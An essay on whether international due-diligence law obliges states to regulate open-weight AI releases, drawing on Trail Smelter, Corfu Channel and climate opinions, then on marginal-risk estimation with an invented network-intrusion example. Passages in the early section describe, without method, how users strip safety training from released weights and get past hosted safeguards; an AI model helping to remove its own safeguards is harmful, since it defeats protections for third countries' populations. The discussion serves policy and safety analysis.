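# Marginal risk and pre-release safeguards as the due-diligence standard for open-weight AI models

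## Open weights and the duty not to harm other states

Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and DeepSeek's R1, are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Once a developer publishes one, people in any country can use it, including those who want help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and the damage may fall on a state that had no say in the release. Under the no-harm rule in international law, a state must prevent activities under its jurisdiction from causing significant harm in other states. The required level of care is called due diligence, which means the state must use the means reasonably available to it to prevent the harm.

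No court is known to have applied the rule to model weights. Anyone applying it has to reason from older disputes, chiefly about factory smoke and naval mines, and check at each step whether the comparison holds for a computer file.

### What publication changes

Weights are numbers, often billions of them. A language model converts a user's text into numbers and combines these with its weights through many multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for each possible next piece of text. During training, the developer's software repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve these predictions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas copying the finished file costs almost nothing.

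Most commercial chatbots run on hosted access: people use the model on its provider's servers, through an app or a programming interface, and never receive the weights. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it a little further on examples of their own. Open-weight release hands over the file itself. (People often call this "open source", but most developers who publish weights keep their training data and code to themselves, and some, like Meta, attach licence conditions. A licence will not trouble someone who is planning a crime.)

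A hosted chatbot can have several safeguards against a user who asks for help with a nerve agent. The developer trains the model to refuse, separate programs on the server scan the request before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the user, and the provider can monitor the account and close it. When the weights are released, only the trained refusal comes with them. The filters are not part of the model, and a person who runs it on a private machine has no reason to install new ones. Further training can change even the refusal, because it is encoded in the weights. Bengio and colleagues describe how malicious users can undo a model's safety training or tune the model for a harmful task, and the developer cannot see them do it.

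Hosted models are not secure either. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past the safeguards on these models at a high rate. But a provider who discovers an attack method can block it for every user at once, whereas a developer who has published weights can only offer a corrected version and hope that people adopt it. The old version remains in circulation. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which deters casual users, but a determined user will find a copy saved or posted elsewhere. This is probably the most important technical fact about open weights for the law, because it means that the developer and its government have to take any measures on the model itself before release.

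Publishing a model's weights also has considerable benefits. It lets researchers and companies that cannot afford to train a leading model build on one, for instance by adapting it to a neglected language or to medical note-taking. Users can keep sensitive data on their own devices, and many more people can look for flaws in the model. Some of the people who benefit live in the foreign countries that a misused model might harm. A government that banned all open release would lose these benefits, so a duty of reasonable care must allow some open release.

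### Smoke and mines

Textbook accounts of the no-harm rule usually begin with a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border. The Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company smelted zinc and lead there, and its sulphurous fumes drifted down the Columbia valley and damaged land in Washington state. Under a 1935 convention, Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for the damage done before 1932, and the two governments sent the remaining questions to three arbitrators. The tribunal awarded another $78,000 in 1938, according to InforMEA, a database of environmental law. In 1941 it stated the general principle, as given in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941), that "no State has the right to use or permit the use of its ..." in a way that injures another state by fumes, where the case is serious and the evidence clear and convincing. The tribunal held Canada responsible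 for the smelter's conduct, although a private company owned it, and put its operations under a lasting regime of control.

The Trail Smelter arbitration is a narrower precedent than its fame suggests. Canada did not dispute the duty not to harm other states, and had already accepted responsibility by treaty for the damage. The arbitrators knew of no earlier international decision on air pollution, and took much of their reasoning from United States Supreme Court decisions in disputes between American states.

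The Corfu Channel case concerned a danger that somebody else had created. On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 45 officers and sailors died. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, never found out who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5, according to its summary of the *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949). The minelayers must have spent at least two hours near a coast that Albania was watching closely, so the Court inferred that Albania knew about the mines. Albanian lookouts also reported the British ships almost two hours before the first explosion, but nobody warned the ships. In its *Judgment of 9 April 1949* the Court based the duty to warn partly on a general principle that a state must not "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate the rights of others.

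In *'Handle with Care'*, the international lawyers Coco and Dias (2024) distinguish the Corfu Channel principle from the no-harm principle. The first applies only if the state knew, or should have known, of the acts in question, while the second can apply as soon as there is a risk of significant harm, even from a lawful activity. The no-harm principle therefore fits open weights better, since a government will seldom know that a particular attack is coming but may well know that a model could help with one. Corfu Channel is still relevant to how a state's knowledge can be proved. Because Albania alone controlled its territory, the Court let Britain prove Albania's knowledge by inference. By analogy, a government that held worrying test results would have trouble claiming that it suspected nothing.

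Neither case closely matches a model release. The fumes from Trail crossed the border on their own, while a model does this kind of damage only when somebody uses it, possibly in a third country and on a machine there. Corfu is closer because unknown outsiders laid the mines, but the mines were in Albanian waters, where Albania could have warned of them. With open weights, the upload may be the only event on the publishing state's territory. The Trail remedy does not carry over either. The tribunal's experts spent three growing seasons learning how wind and weather spread the gas so that the smelter could adjust its operations, but once weights are published, there is no comparable operation to adjust.

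Some lawyers also doubt that the rule extends beyond the environment. The ICJ's most prominent recent statement of it, a unanimous advisory opinion on climate change of July 2025, refers to an "obligation to prevent significant damage to the environment", as the United Nations information centre UNRIC quotes it. The draft articles on prevention by the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, cover only physical uses of territory with physical effects abroad. Coco and Dias reply that the rule originated in disputes over weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda, and that states have also accepted some non-physical harms, such as the cost of relocating a population. The objection is strongest against claims about disinformation or stolen data. If a model helped someone cause an epidemic, the harm would be as physical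 as the damage at Trail, though it would still have come about through a download.

### A duty of effort

The no-harm rule requires a state to make proper efforts to prevent harm to its neighbours, but does not make it liable for all harm they suffer. In the United Nations text of the climate opinion, due diligence is the "required standard of conduct", and lawyers accordingly call the duty an obligation of conduct. A doctor has a similar duty. One who examines a patient carefully and prescribes the accepted drug has met it even if the patient dies, while one who prescribes without asking about allergies has broken it even if the patient has no reaction. Similarly, a state that took every reasonable precaution over a model would have done nothing wrong even if a terrorist used it, but a state that allowed a dangerous model to be released unexamined would have breached its duty even if no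 harm followed.

Writers disagree about whether a state that was careless but lucky has already broken the law. Coco and Dias hold that a state breaches the no-harm principle only once harm has occurred and the state of origin has failed to compensate the victim. On the stricter view, which the example of the careless doctor illustrates, the failure to take care is itself the breach. The disagreement affects when another state can complain. It matters less to a government deciding what to require, because once harm has occurred, it is too late to take precautions over the weights.

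The Trail tribunal illustrated the limits of this duty with a Swiss case about a shooting range. The canton of Soleure obtained an injunction against a range in neighbouring Argovia that endangered its territory. Argovia drew up improvements, which Soleure called inadequate, but the Swiss Federal Court allowed shooting to resume once the work was complete. The court said Soleure's demand that all danger disappear "apparently goes too far", because the country there was flat, only mountain valleys offered perfectly safe ranges, and the local communes had a duty to provide target practice. It also held that a range near the border needed no more precautions than one in the interior. So some risk to neighbours may remain where an activity has real value, provided the required precautions are taken first. Those who demand that open-weight models be proved harmless are probably asking for more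 than the law does. How much care is enough depends on factors such as the gravity of the possible harm and the state's means.

### Whose act is the release?

A private company's release of a model is not, by itself, an act of the state. The International Law Commission wrote in its 2001 commentary on state responsibility that the conduct of private persons "is not as such attributable to the State". The state is responsible for what it required of the company and what it neglected to require. The law firm Hausfeld describes the same division for greenhouse gases in its account of the climate opinion. A company's emissions are not the state's act, but a failure to regulate them with due diligence can be. The Trail Smelter tribunal used harsher language, calling Canada "responsible" for the smelter's conduct, but it went on to describe Canada's duty as seeing to it that the smelter behaved.

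When a ministry or a military laboratory publishes the weights, the release is an act of the state, because Article 4 of the Commission's articles treats the conduct of any state organ that way. Article 8 extends this to private persons who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control, which would cover a company that published a model because the government told it to. Attribution is harder to settle when a government subsidises a developer, lends it computing power and praises openness as national policy without ordering a release. According to the International Law Commission, the degree of control was a key issue when the ICJ had to decide whether the United States was responsible for the conduct of the contras, the Nicaraguan rebels it backed. The Court did not think general support was enough. By that measure, a subsidy alone would not make the company's release an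 act of the state.

A state that publishes a model itself cannot claim that it lacked the legal power to inspect the model or delay its release, so a court could reasonably expect more of it. Even so, only the publication is attributable to the state. A criminal who later downloads the model acts on his own account, unless he is also working for the state. The injured country would still have to show that the state failed to take due care in publishing the weights, given the precautions it took or omitted.

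### The case for an existing duty to regulate AI

Several scholars argue that states already have a duty to regulate dangerous AI, even without a new treaty. Coco and Dias base this duty on due diligence, a standard they find in a "patchwork" of rules: the two principles above, and others in human rights law and the law of war. They argue that these rules apply to every technology, including AI. Although a state can hardly foresee what an unpredictable system will do, they answer that the unpredictability is itself well documented. For example, a state that lets its companies use facial recognition on foreign ethnic groups missing from the training data should have known that the software might fail. The measures they propose include impact assessments, testing and continued oversight.

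The chapter was written in July 2021, however, and its examples concern the use of AI systems. Extending its argument to open weights means also holding a state to a standard of care for uses that it neither chooses nor sees. Corfu Channel gives some support for this, though how much is an open question. In that case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships about mines it was not found to have laid.

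In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) consider a much larger harm, human extinction, and admit that nobody knows how likely it is. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying preventive measures. They argue that this has become a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to act. Their best authority is a 2011 advisory opinion from the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The chamber tied precaution to due diligence and found that the duty of due diligence applies where there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the evidence is incomplete.

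The exact duties that the precautionary principle imposes remain unclear. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general or customary law, and some scholars confine it to the environment. It is therefore an uncertain basis for a free-standing duty to regulate AI. It works better as a guide to what due diligence means when the evidence is incomplete and the step cannot be undone, both of which are true of publishing weights. Using it this way does not require believing that AI could cause human extinction, because the risk of a serious cyberattack would be enough.

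No ruling settles whether either argument is right, or how it would apply to a file that anyone can copy. A court hearing such a case would have to decide which precautions a reasonable state requires before the weights of a powerful model are made public. The main candidates are tests for dangerous capabilities, a staged release and safeguards that survive modification. The government would probably argue that the release added little risk because similar models were already available abroad, and the court would have to decide whether that excuses the missing precautions.

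## What due diligence requires of a state

No treaty lists the precautions that a state must take before a developer on its territory publishes an AI model. Lawyers would have to derive these from a few texts about mills, mines and pollution. The most detailed is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), a set of rules for dangerous but lawful activities. The articles are not a treaty. Pemmaraju, who led the later drafting as the Commission's special rapporteur, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023) that the United Nations General Assembly only "took note" of them. Courts still use them as a guide to customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do in the belief that the law requires it. The International Court of Justice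 quoted the commentary in its 2025 climate opinion.

Four judicial texts give more detail on what the standard requires. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the ICJ decided a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over mills on the river they share. The other three are advisory opinions. The seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) issued one in 2011 on deep seabed activities, the full tribunal issued one on greenhouse gases and the sea (ITLOS, 2024), and the ICJ issued one on climate change in July 2025. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but Cheigh (2024), in *Understanding Stringent Due Diligence in the ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, describes them as authoritative statements of the law. All four texts deal with physical damage, mostly to the environment.

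### When the duty begins

Article 3 of the 2001 articles requires a state to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm in other states, or at least to minimise the risk of it. The Commission explained that "significant" harm is more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. The harm must have a real effect on something like health, industry or property, and it must be objectively measurable.

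Whether a risk falls under Article 2 depends on both the probability and the magnitude of the harm. The article covers a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm, but not a very low probability of harm that is merely significant. The Commission gave no formula, but comparing expected deaths shows why a remote danger can qualify. A 1 in 10,000 chance of an epidemic that kills a million people amounts to 100 expected deaths, the same as a 1 in 10 chance of an accident that kills a thousand. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon may therefore cross the threshold even if hardly any of its users would ever try to make one. The ICJ added in 2025 that many small contributions can together create a significant risk.

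The risk must also be foreseeable. The Commission judged this from the viewpoint of a "properly informed observer", so a risk exists in law even if the people in charge underestimated or never noticed it. Harm that no such observer could have foreseen does not prove that the activity was risky. This matters for AI because developers sometimes discover abilities in a model that they did not plan. A government could not use a lack of testing as an excuse, since article 3 also obliges it to find out which activities on its territory are dangerous. But if competent testers had tested the model thoroughly and found no danger, a later attack would not by itself show a breach.

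The duty continues after an activity has begun. The Commission gave the example of a perfectly safe reservoir that becomes risky to operate after an earthquake. Something similar could happen to a published model if a researcher found a cheap way to get a dangerous capability out of it. The developer cannot recall the weights the way an owner can drain a reservoir, so the government can only warn other states and apply the lesson to the next release.

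### The standard of a good government

Due diligence can require more care than a state normally takes at home. Britain and the United States disputed this after the American Civil War, in which the *Alabama*, built for the Confederacy by a British shipyard, raided Union merchant ships. In the arbitration that followed, Britain defined due diligence as "such care as Governments ordinarily employ in their domestic concerns", while the United States wanted a diligence "proportioned to the magnitude of the subject". According to the International Law Commission, the tribunal seems to have preferred the American definition, and it criticised Britain for overlooking a neutral state's obligation to amend its laws when they were insufficient.

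The *Alabama* case resembles a model release more closely than the Trail smelter case does, because a private firm made something on one state's territory and other people used it to do damage elsewhere. The precedent has limits, since the tribunal applied rules about neutrality in war that Britain had accepted by treaty. The point about inadequate laws still carries over well, so a government with no statute allowing it to examine or delay a release could not use that lack of powers as a defence.

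Modern courts also apply an objective test. ITLOS accepted that each state chooses its own measures against marine pollution, but held that these cannot simply be "whatever measures States deem necessary". The ICJ took the same view in the climate opinion. A minister's sincere belief that a release was safe would therefore not be enough if a reasonable government with the same information would have acted differently.

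The Commission described the required care as that of "a good Government", one with a working legal system and enough resources to control and monitor dangerous activities. In *Pulp Mills* the ICJ required both suitable rules and vigilance in enforcing them against public and private operators. Article 6 of the 2001 articles also requires the state's prior authorisation for any activity within their scope. When a private company carries out the activity, the Commission limited the state's duty to setting up and applying a regulatory framework. In 1986, after pollution from the Sandoz chemical company entered the Rhine, Switzerland accepted responsibility for not regulating its pharmaceutical industry adequately.

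By analogy, officials would need the power to demand the results of a developer's safety tests, someone competent to read them and a way to stop a release, but they would not have to run the tests themselves. A voluntary promise by developers would probably not be enough if the government could not check or enforce it.

### What makes the standard higher or lower

The care required of a state rises with the danger. The Commission reserved the highest standard for "ultrahazardous" activities, in which disaster is rare but grave, and the seabed chamber said in 2011 that diligence must be "more severe for the riskier activities". Under this approach, a small translation model would need very little scrutiny, while a model that might help a novice make a pathogen would call for something closer to the care that states take over nuclear plants. ITLOS also counts urgency as a factor, and with open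 weights the urgency comes before release.

The standard becomes more demanding when there is strong evidence that harm is likely, and it also requires the state to look for evidence. In the United Nations text of the climate opinion, the ICJ says that states must "actively pursue" the scientific information they need to assess a risk. For the climate, the Court could use the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the participating governments accepted as the best available science. No body has that standing for AI. The *International AI Safety Report* perhaps comes closest, but it surveys the field as a whole, and the developer of a new model holds much of the evidence about it. A government that took this duty seriously would have to ask the developer for that evidence before release.

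The state must also use readily available technology. The ICJ allowed that cost may be crucial here, and that technologies that create their own risks call for caution. This would favour a cheap safeguard that developers already use over one that has only been demonstrated in a laboratory.

International rules and standards are also a measure of what is reasonable. The ICJ included non-binding norms and recommended technical practices among them, so a precaution could become part of the legal standard without a treaty on AI. But complying with an agreed rule is not always enough. ITLOS rejected some governments' argument that complying with the Paris Agreement on climate change was all the law of the sea required of a state. Similarly, a government could not be sure it had met its duty merely because its developers followed an industry code.

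Under both climate opinions, due diligence requires more of states with greater means. The ICJ added that a poor state's failure to act on scientific information it cannot obtain or use may not be a breach. The Court looked to each state's circumstances rather than simply dividing states into developed and developing, and said that more is due from a state as its capacity grows. Limited means cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption. The state where a leading open-weight model originates will seldom be able to plead limited means, because a country whose companies can afford to train such a model can also afford to have it examined. The plea might help a small country where a start-up has modified somebody else's model, but even there, article 4 of the 2001 articles would call for the government to seek help from a competent international organisation where necessary.

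Precaution concerns what a state should do while the evidence is incomplete. The ICJ strengthened its legal standing in the 2025 opinion by adopting the seabed chamber's view that precaution is an integral part of due diligence. ITLOS had already held in 2024 that a state breaches its duty if it disregards a risk, even when the evidence about probability and severity is insufficient. So a government should not wait for the first confirmed AI-assisted attack before it requires safeguards, but it does not have to act on every imaginable catastrophe. The ICJ used wording from the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement of environmental principles, that refers to "cost-effective measures", and the Commission expected a complaining state to show more than "a vague and unsubstantiated apprehension". Test results in which a model gave real help with a difficult step in making a weapon would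 be much better grounds for action than a general fear of AI.

### Warning other states

Due diligence also imposes procedural duties. A state must have the risk assessed before it decides whether to allow the activity, a duty the ICJ affirmed in *Pulp Mills*. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, article 8 of the 2001 articles requires the state to notify the states likely to suffer it and send them the technical information. It must then delay its decision for up to six months while they respond. In 2025, the ICJ described a more flexible duty, under which a state must notify and consult other states when a planned activity creates a risk of significant harm and their involvement is necessary to work out the right measures.

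The procedure is easier to apply to a dam than to a published model, because a government can see which countries lie downstream of a dam, while a model may reach a criminal anywhere. Almost every state would therefore be entitled to notice. The International Law Commission suggested that states exchange information through international organisations when a danger may affect many countries. Giving notice also carries a risk, because a detailed report on how a model helps with a pathogen could help an attacker. A court would probably accept a confidential warning that left out those details, provided it came early enough for other governments to prepare.

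Under article 11, a state that has received no notice can request it if it documents reasonable grounds for concern. The state hosting the activity must then either give notice or explain in writing why it need not. If the explanation does not satisfy the requesting state, the two must consult, and the host state may have to suspend the activity for a reasonable period during the consultations. This right would help a government worried about a foreign model only if it learned of the release beforehand, and developers often announce a model on the day they publish it.

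### "Stringent" diligence and a rising standard

In their climate opinions, ITLOS and the ICJ both called the standard for greenhouse gases "stringent". ITLOS cited the high risk of serious and irreversible harm, while the ICJ called for a "heightened degree of vigilance and prevention". Neither defined the word precisely. Perhaps the best indication of what it means in practice is the ICJ's reading of the Paris Agreement, under which each state sets its own climate plan. The Court said that states do not have unfettered discretion over these plans and that each must do its utmost to make its plan as ambitious as possible. That duty comes from a treaty, but it suggests that judges applying a stringent standard would scrutinize a state's choice of measures, not just check that it had acted.

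It is uncertain whether a court would hold states to a stringent standard over open weights. The gravity of the worst outcomes and the impossibility of recalling a released file both support one. But the ICJ also relied on the risk to the climate being "indisputably established", and the risk that an AI model will help cause an epidemic is not. A court might reach a similar result through the Commission's category of ultrahazardous activities, which depends on how bad a rare disaster would be and does not require agreement about how often it will happen.

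The standard also changes with time. The Commission says due diligence requires a state "to keep abreast of technological changes and scientific developments", because a procedure that is reasonable today may not be later. In 1997, the ICJ applied this idea to a Danube power plant that Hungary and Czechoslovakia had planned in a treaty twenty years earlier. It told the parties to "look afresh" at the plant's environmental effects in light of newer requirements.

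The standard tends to rise because research helps states foresee more harms and gives them more ways to address them. A court should still judge a government's handling of a model released in 2023 by what an informed observer could have known that year, and should not fault it for omitting a test that nobody had yet invented. However, a government that approves a new model today could not rely on the checks of 2023. Since the required care is proportional to the danger, the standard should also be able to fall if research shows that a feared ability gives criminals little help.

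### Does publishing a file have physical consequences?

The 2001 articles apply only to activities that may cause harm "through their physical consequences", and the analogy with open weights is weakest here. The activity itself must have a physical quality, and the harm must result from that quality. The Commission gave the example of a stockpile of weapons. The articles cover the danger that the stockpile will blow up by accident, because that danger comes from the explosive properties of the materials, but they don't cover the danger of war, because keeping weapons does not mean that anyone will use them in war.

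Publishing weights probably fails this test, because the file does nothing until somebody runs it, and the harm depends on that person's decision to commit a crime. Although an epidemic would be physical harm, the danger lies in the information, as it would with a printed recipe for nerve gas, and not in the hardware that stores it. The stockpile example is an imperfect comparison because the owner of a stockpile normally keeps it locked up. An arms depot that let every visitor take a weapon home would be a closer one, but the Commission did not discuss such a case. Even there, the harm would come from visitors using the weapons, and the Commission left out that kind of link.

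The customary no-harm rule may be wider than the articles. The Commission limited the articles to keep the topic to "a manageable scope" and to exclude harm from monetary or social policies. It did not claim that states owe one another no care over other kinds of harm. It also cited the *Alabama* and Corfu Channel cases, which concerned damage that other people did with ships and mines. The 2025 climate opinion offers some further support, because the ICJ's summary of the governments' arguments described the duty to prevent environmental harm as derived from a more general no-harm principle. However, the ICJ's conclusions dealt only with the environment.

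Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand barrister and now the Commission's special rapporteur on due diligence, addresses this uncertainty in a lecture. According to the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast's announcement, she asks whether the ICJ has "opened the door" to a general duty not to harm other states' rights and interests. The alternative is that due diligence is only a standard of conduct, which applies when another rule already creates a duty.

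Oyarzábal (2026), a fellow member of the Commission, proposes one answer in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*. Oyarzábal would treat the no-harm rule as the broad foundation and the prevention of environmental damage as a more detailed rule built on it, with due diligence as the measure of compliance. The broad rule could then cover open weights, but part of the environmental analogy would be weaker. Oyarzábal assigns the threshold of significant harm and the duty to assess environmental impact to the environmental rule, and warns against distorting such features by applying them elsewhere. Reasonableness, foreseeability, state control and the idea of good government are easier to apply to open weights because, on this account, they have belonged to due diligence since the late nineteenth century, long before modern environmental law.

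The 2001 articles are therefore best used as evidence of how careful states handle dangerous activities. A state sued over a model could fairly object if its opponent treated them as rules that directly governed the release.

### The dispute over cyberspace

States have argued for years about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. The argument is relevant to model weights because in both cases the harm reaches its victims through computers. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) describes how the present position arose in *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026). In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by digital means. In 2021 a further group explained that a state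 has the necessary knowledge if it is aware of such an act or has received notice of it in good faith. The state should then take reasonable and feasible steps to stop the act, but it has no duty to monitor everything on its networks.

Some governments hold that a binding rule underlies the voluntary norm. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the member states of the European Union called on every country to exercise due diligence against malicious cyber operations from its territory, "consistent with international law". Scholars who agree start from general international law. Dias and Coco (2022), who hold that existing duties apply to any technology, write of "the fallacy of 'cyberspace'" in *Cyber due diligence in international law*. On this view, no special cyber rule is necessary, because a state's existing duties already cover the computers on its territory.

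Other states accept the norm only as a voluntary commitment, and some scholars defend their position. Customary law needs both a general practice and a belief among states that the law requires it, and these scholars find too little of either in cyberspace. They also accuse their opponents of describing the law they want as the law that exists. Governments' choice of the word "voluntary" is good evidence for the sceptics, at least against a rule specific to cyberspace. EU Cyber Direct's *Due Diligence* contrasts European and Chinese views. This difference has some importance for open weights because DeepSeek and several other prominent developers are Chinese.

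Much of this disagreement is about the burden of proof. If a general rule covers new technology unless states have excluded it, the sceptics must show an exclusion, and a voluntary norm that exists alongside the rule hardly counts as one. Those who assert a duty bear the burden if each new field needs its own state practice, and they have not yet met it. The climate opinion slightly favours the first approach. Some governments had argued that the duty to prevent environmental harm covered only direct damage across a border, but the ICJ disagreed and extended the duty to the global climate. However, the Court was applying environmental law, where it had already recognised a general duty, and it has not done so for digital harm.

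Whether or not the cyber norm is binding, a claimant would need the wider no-harm rule to challenge a state over an open-weight release. The cyber norm covers wrongful operations that the state knows about, such as an attack from a server on its soil. A model release is normally lawful and precedes any attack, and the attacker may never use the publishing state's networks. A state could therefore accept the cyber norm as binding and still deny that it owed any care over the release.

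A government can identify the few companies training the most capable models without inspecting every file its residents upload, so the rule against general monitoring is also less of an obstacle than it may appear.

A more authoritative answer may come from the International Law Commission, which took up the topic in 2025 (*Due diligence in international law*, 2025). According to UNIDIR, Ridings's first report, in 2026, acknowledged that the legal character of due diligence is unclear and proposed looking for elements common to all fields, possibly including digital technology. That work is at an early stage, and governments will have to decide on releases without it in the meantime.

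### How the value of openness counts

Article 9 of the 2001 articles requires the states concerned to consult in good faith if any of them asks, and to seek solutions based on "an equitable balance of interests". If the talks fail, the state of origin may go ahead with the activity, but it must still take the threatened states' interests into account.

Under Article 10, the states should weigh the degree of risk and the chances of preventing or repairing the harm against the activity's social, economic and technical advantages. They should also consider the cost of prevention, who is willing to pay for it, whether the activity could take place elsewhere or by other means, and what standards apply to comparable activities. The list is open-ended and gives no factor priority. The Commission supported this approach with a 1927 German judgment on the waters of the Danube, in which the court compared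 the injury to one state with the advantage to the other.

The benefits of open weights count among these advantages. Article 10 mentions advantages for the state of origin, but its list is open, so a government could also cite benefits for users abroad. The Commission added that the cost of prevention should not make the activity economically unviable. A testing programme that a large company could easily afford could end a university project, so a sensible rule would vary with the danger of the model and perhaps exempt most small models.

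Other factors weigh against release. Nobody can withdraw published weights, and compensation cannot undo a death. The Commission also referred to "other means", having in mind a factory that could replace a harmful chemical with a safer one. A government might similarly ask whether hosted access would provide most of a model's benefits with less risk. Hosted access would still provide help with writing or programming, but it would not suit a hospital that must keep patient records on its own computers. The comparison should therefore focus on the benefits that depend on publishing the weights, not on the general usefulness of AI.

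While the International Law Commission was drafting these articles, the General Assembly's legal committee discussed whether such balancing diluted the duty of due diligence. According to the Commission's drafting record, the special rapporteur thought the balancing merely defined the duty in a mutually acceptable way and "did not subtract from it". If that is right, the value of open release can justify accepting some remaining risk, as the need for target practice did in the Swiss shooting-range case. It can also justify rejecting a ruinously expensive precaution, but it cannot excuse a state that left out a cheap one that would have worked.

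### Five questions for a proposed safeguard

None of these texts contains a ready-made test for a single precaution. Their factors can, however, be turned into questions for a court to ask about any safeguard that a state allegedly should have required:

1. Was it known? The court would ask what a properly informed observer would have known, at the time of release, about both the danger and this way of reducing it.
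2. Was it available? The answer depends on the state's money, expertise and access to technology, including help that it could have obtained from others.
3. Would it have been effective? It need not have removed the whole danger, but it should have made serious harm less likely or less severe. A licence that forbids terrorism would fail here. Some doubt about how well a measure works is not a sufficient reason to omit it when the possible harm is grave and the cost is low.
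4. Was it proportionate? Its cost, including any benefits of openness that it would have destroyed, must be reasonable in relation to the harm it could have prevented.
5. Did accepted standards call for it? Voluntary standards and common practice count as evidence. Their absence makes a claim harder to prove but does not defeat it, because a whole industry can be careless.

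## What marginal risk means and how it is measured

Whether a safeguard would have worked, and whether it was worth its cost, both depend on how much harm the release would add. If publishing a model made no difference to anyone's safety, holding it back would prevent nothing. Writers on AI policy call the added amount marginal risk, which is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it:

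Marginal risk = E(H | release) − E(H | no release)

H is the harm over a stated period, such as deaths in a year. E is the expected value, the average of all possible outcomes weighted by probability. Suppose a release raised the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 1,000 people from 1% to 1.5%. Expected deaths would rise from 10 to 15 a year, so the marginal risk would be five deaths a year. Marginal risk can also be negative, if a model helps defenders more than it helps attackers.

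Most disagreements about marginal risk are about the second term, the baseline. Even without the release, other companies would keep publishing models, criminals would keep finding ways around the safeguards on hosted models, and software firms would keep fixing bugs. Before a release, an analyst has to forecast what would happen both with it and without it. Afterwards, the analyst can see what happened with the release but still has to guess what would have happened without it.

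### Six steps for estimating it

An open-weight model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics. This sounds alarming, but the same information is on the internet. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, use this example to show how two researchers can look at the same model and disagree completely about its danger. They propose that anyone assessing a particular misuse should go through six steps:

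1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse, the people who might attempt it and the resources they have. A lone scammer would use a model differently from a foreign intelligence service.
2. Describe the existing risk, for instance how much money people already lose to fraudulent emails that no open-weight model helped to write.
3. Describe the existing defences. A spam filter can stop a fraudulent email whether a person or a machine wrote it.
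4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk. A model may only repeat what Wikipedia offers, or it may make a new kind of attack possible or produce more material than the police can handle.
5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the new risk. Defences change in response to attacks, and the model itself may help to build them.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve or become cheaper to run.

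Kapoor and colleagues then scored seven earlier studies, each on a different commonly feared misuse, against these steps. Only the study of computer-generated images of child sexual abuse completed all six. Its researchers found that such images made up less than 1% of the material on the forums they examined, that most of the images came from the openly available Stable Diffusion models, and that users had disabled the watermarks. Four studies, on targeted email scams, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, contained no evidence for the fourth step. The disinformation study, for example, showed that AI makes propaganda cheaper to write but left out the probably larger cost of spreading it through accounts that a social media company will not shut down.

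Kapoor and colleagues say only that six of the seven studies do not, on their own, show an added risk. This does not prove that open-weight models are safe. They also chose studies that discussed openness, whether or not those studies set out to compare open models with anything else, so the scores describe the state of the evidence in early 2024 better than the quality of the research.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps themselves, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities. Attackers had used other tools for this for years, defenders could use the same models, and both ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 found the flaw in a sample piece of code. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because anyone could tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it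 on a laptop, and people had already done so to real victims. An assessment of a model's marginal risk should therefore specify the misuse.

The finding on software vulnerabilities depended on a stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. By late 2026 that assumption looks much weaker, given the evidence on cyberattacks below. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that the framework covers only dangers somebody has thought of and provides no way to weigh risks against benefits.

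The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) applied the idea of marginal risk in its July 2024 report on open weights. It compared the risks and benefits of open-weight models with those of closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and with those of other technologies. The agency found too little evidence to justify restricting the models then available, or to rule out restrictions later, and it recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues similarly ask how far open-weight models raise risk beyond what existing alternatives allow, but they use the comparison to interpret the evidence rather than to reach a policy decision.

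The measurement of marginal risk is less developed than the concept. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the added risk of open models over closed ones as still unclear.

### One model and three baselines

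The choice of baseline can matter more than anything about the model. In an invented example, an open-weight model called Heron can help people break into company networks. Testers give moderately skilled volunteers different tools and count how many of 100 attempts on a practice network succeed. With Heron, 40 succeed.

| Baseline | Successes without Heron | Successes with Heron | Added by Heron |
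|---|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 5 | 40 | 35 |
| Closed model with its safeguards on | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| Strongest existing open-weight model | 38 | 40 | 2 |

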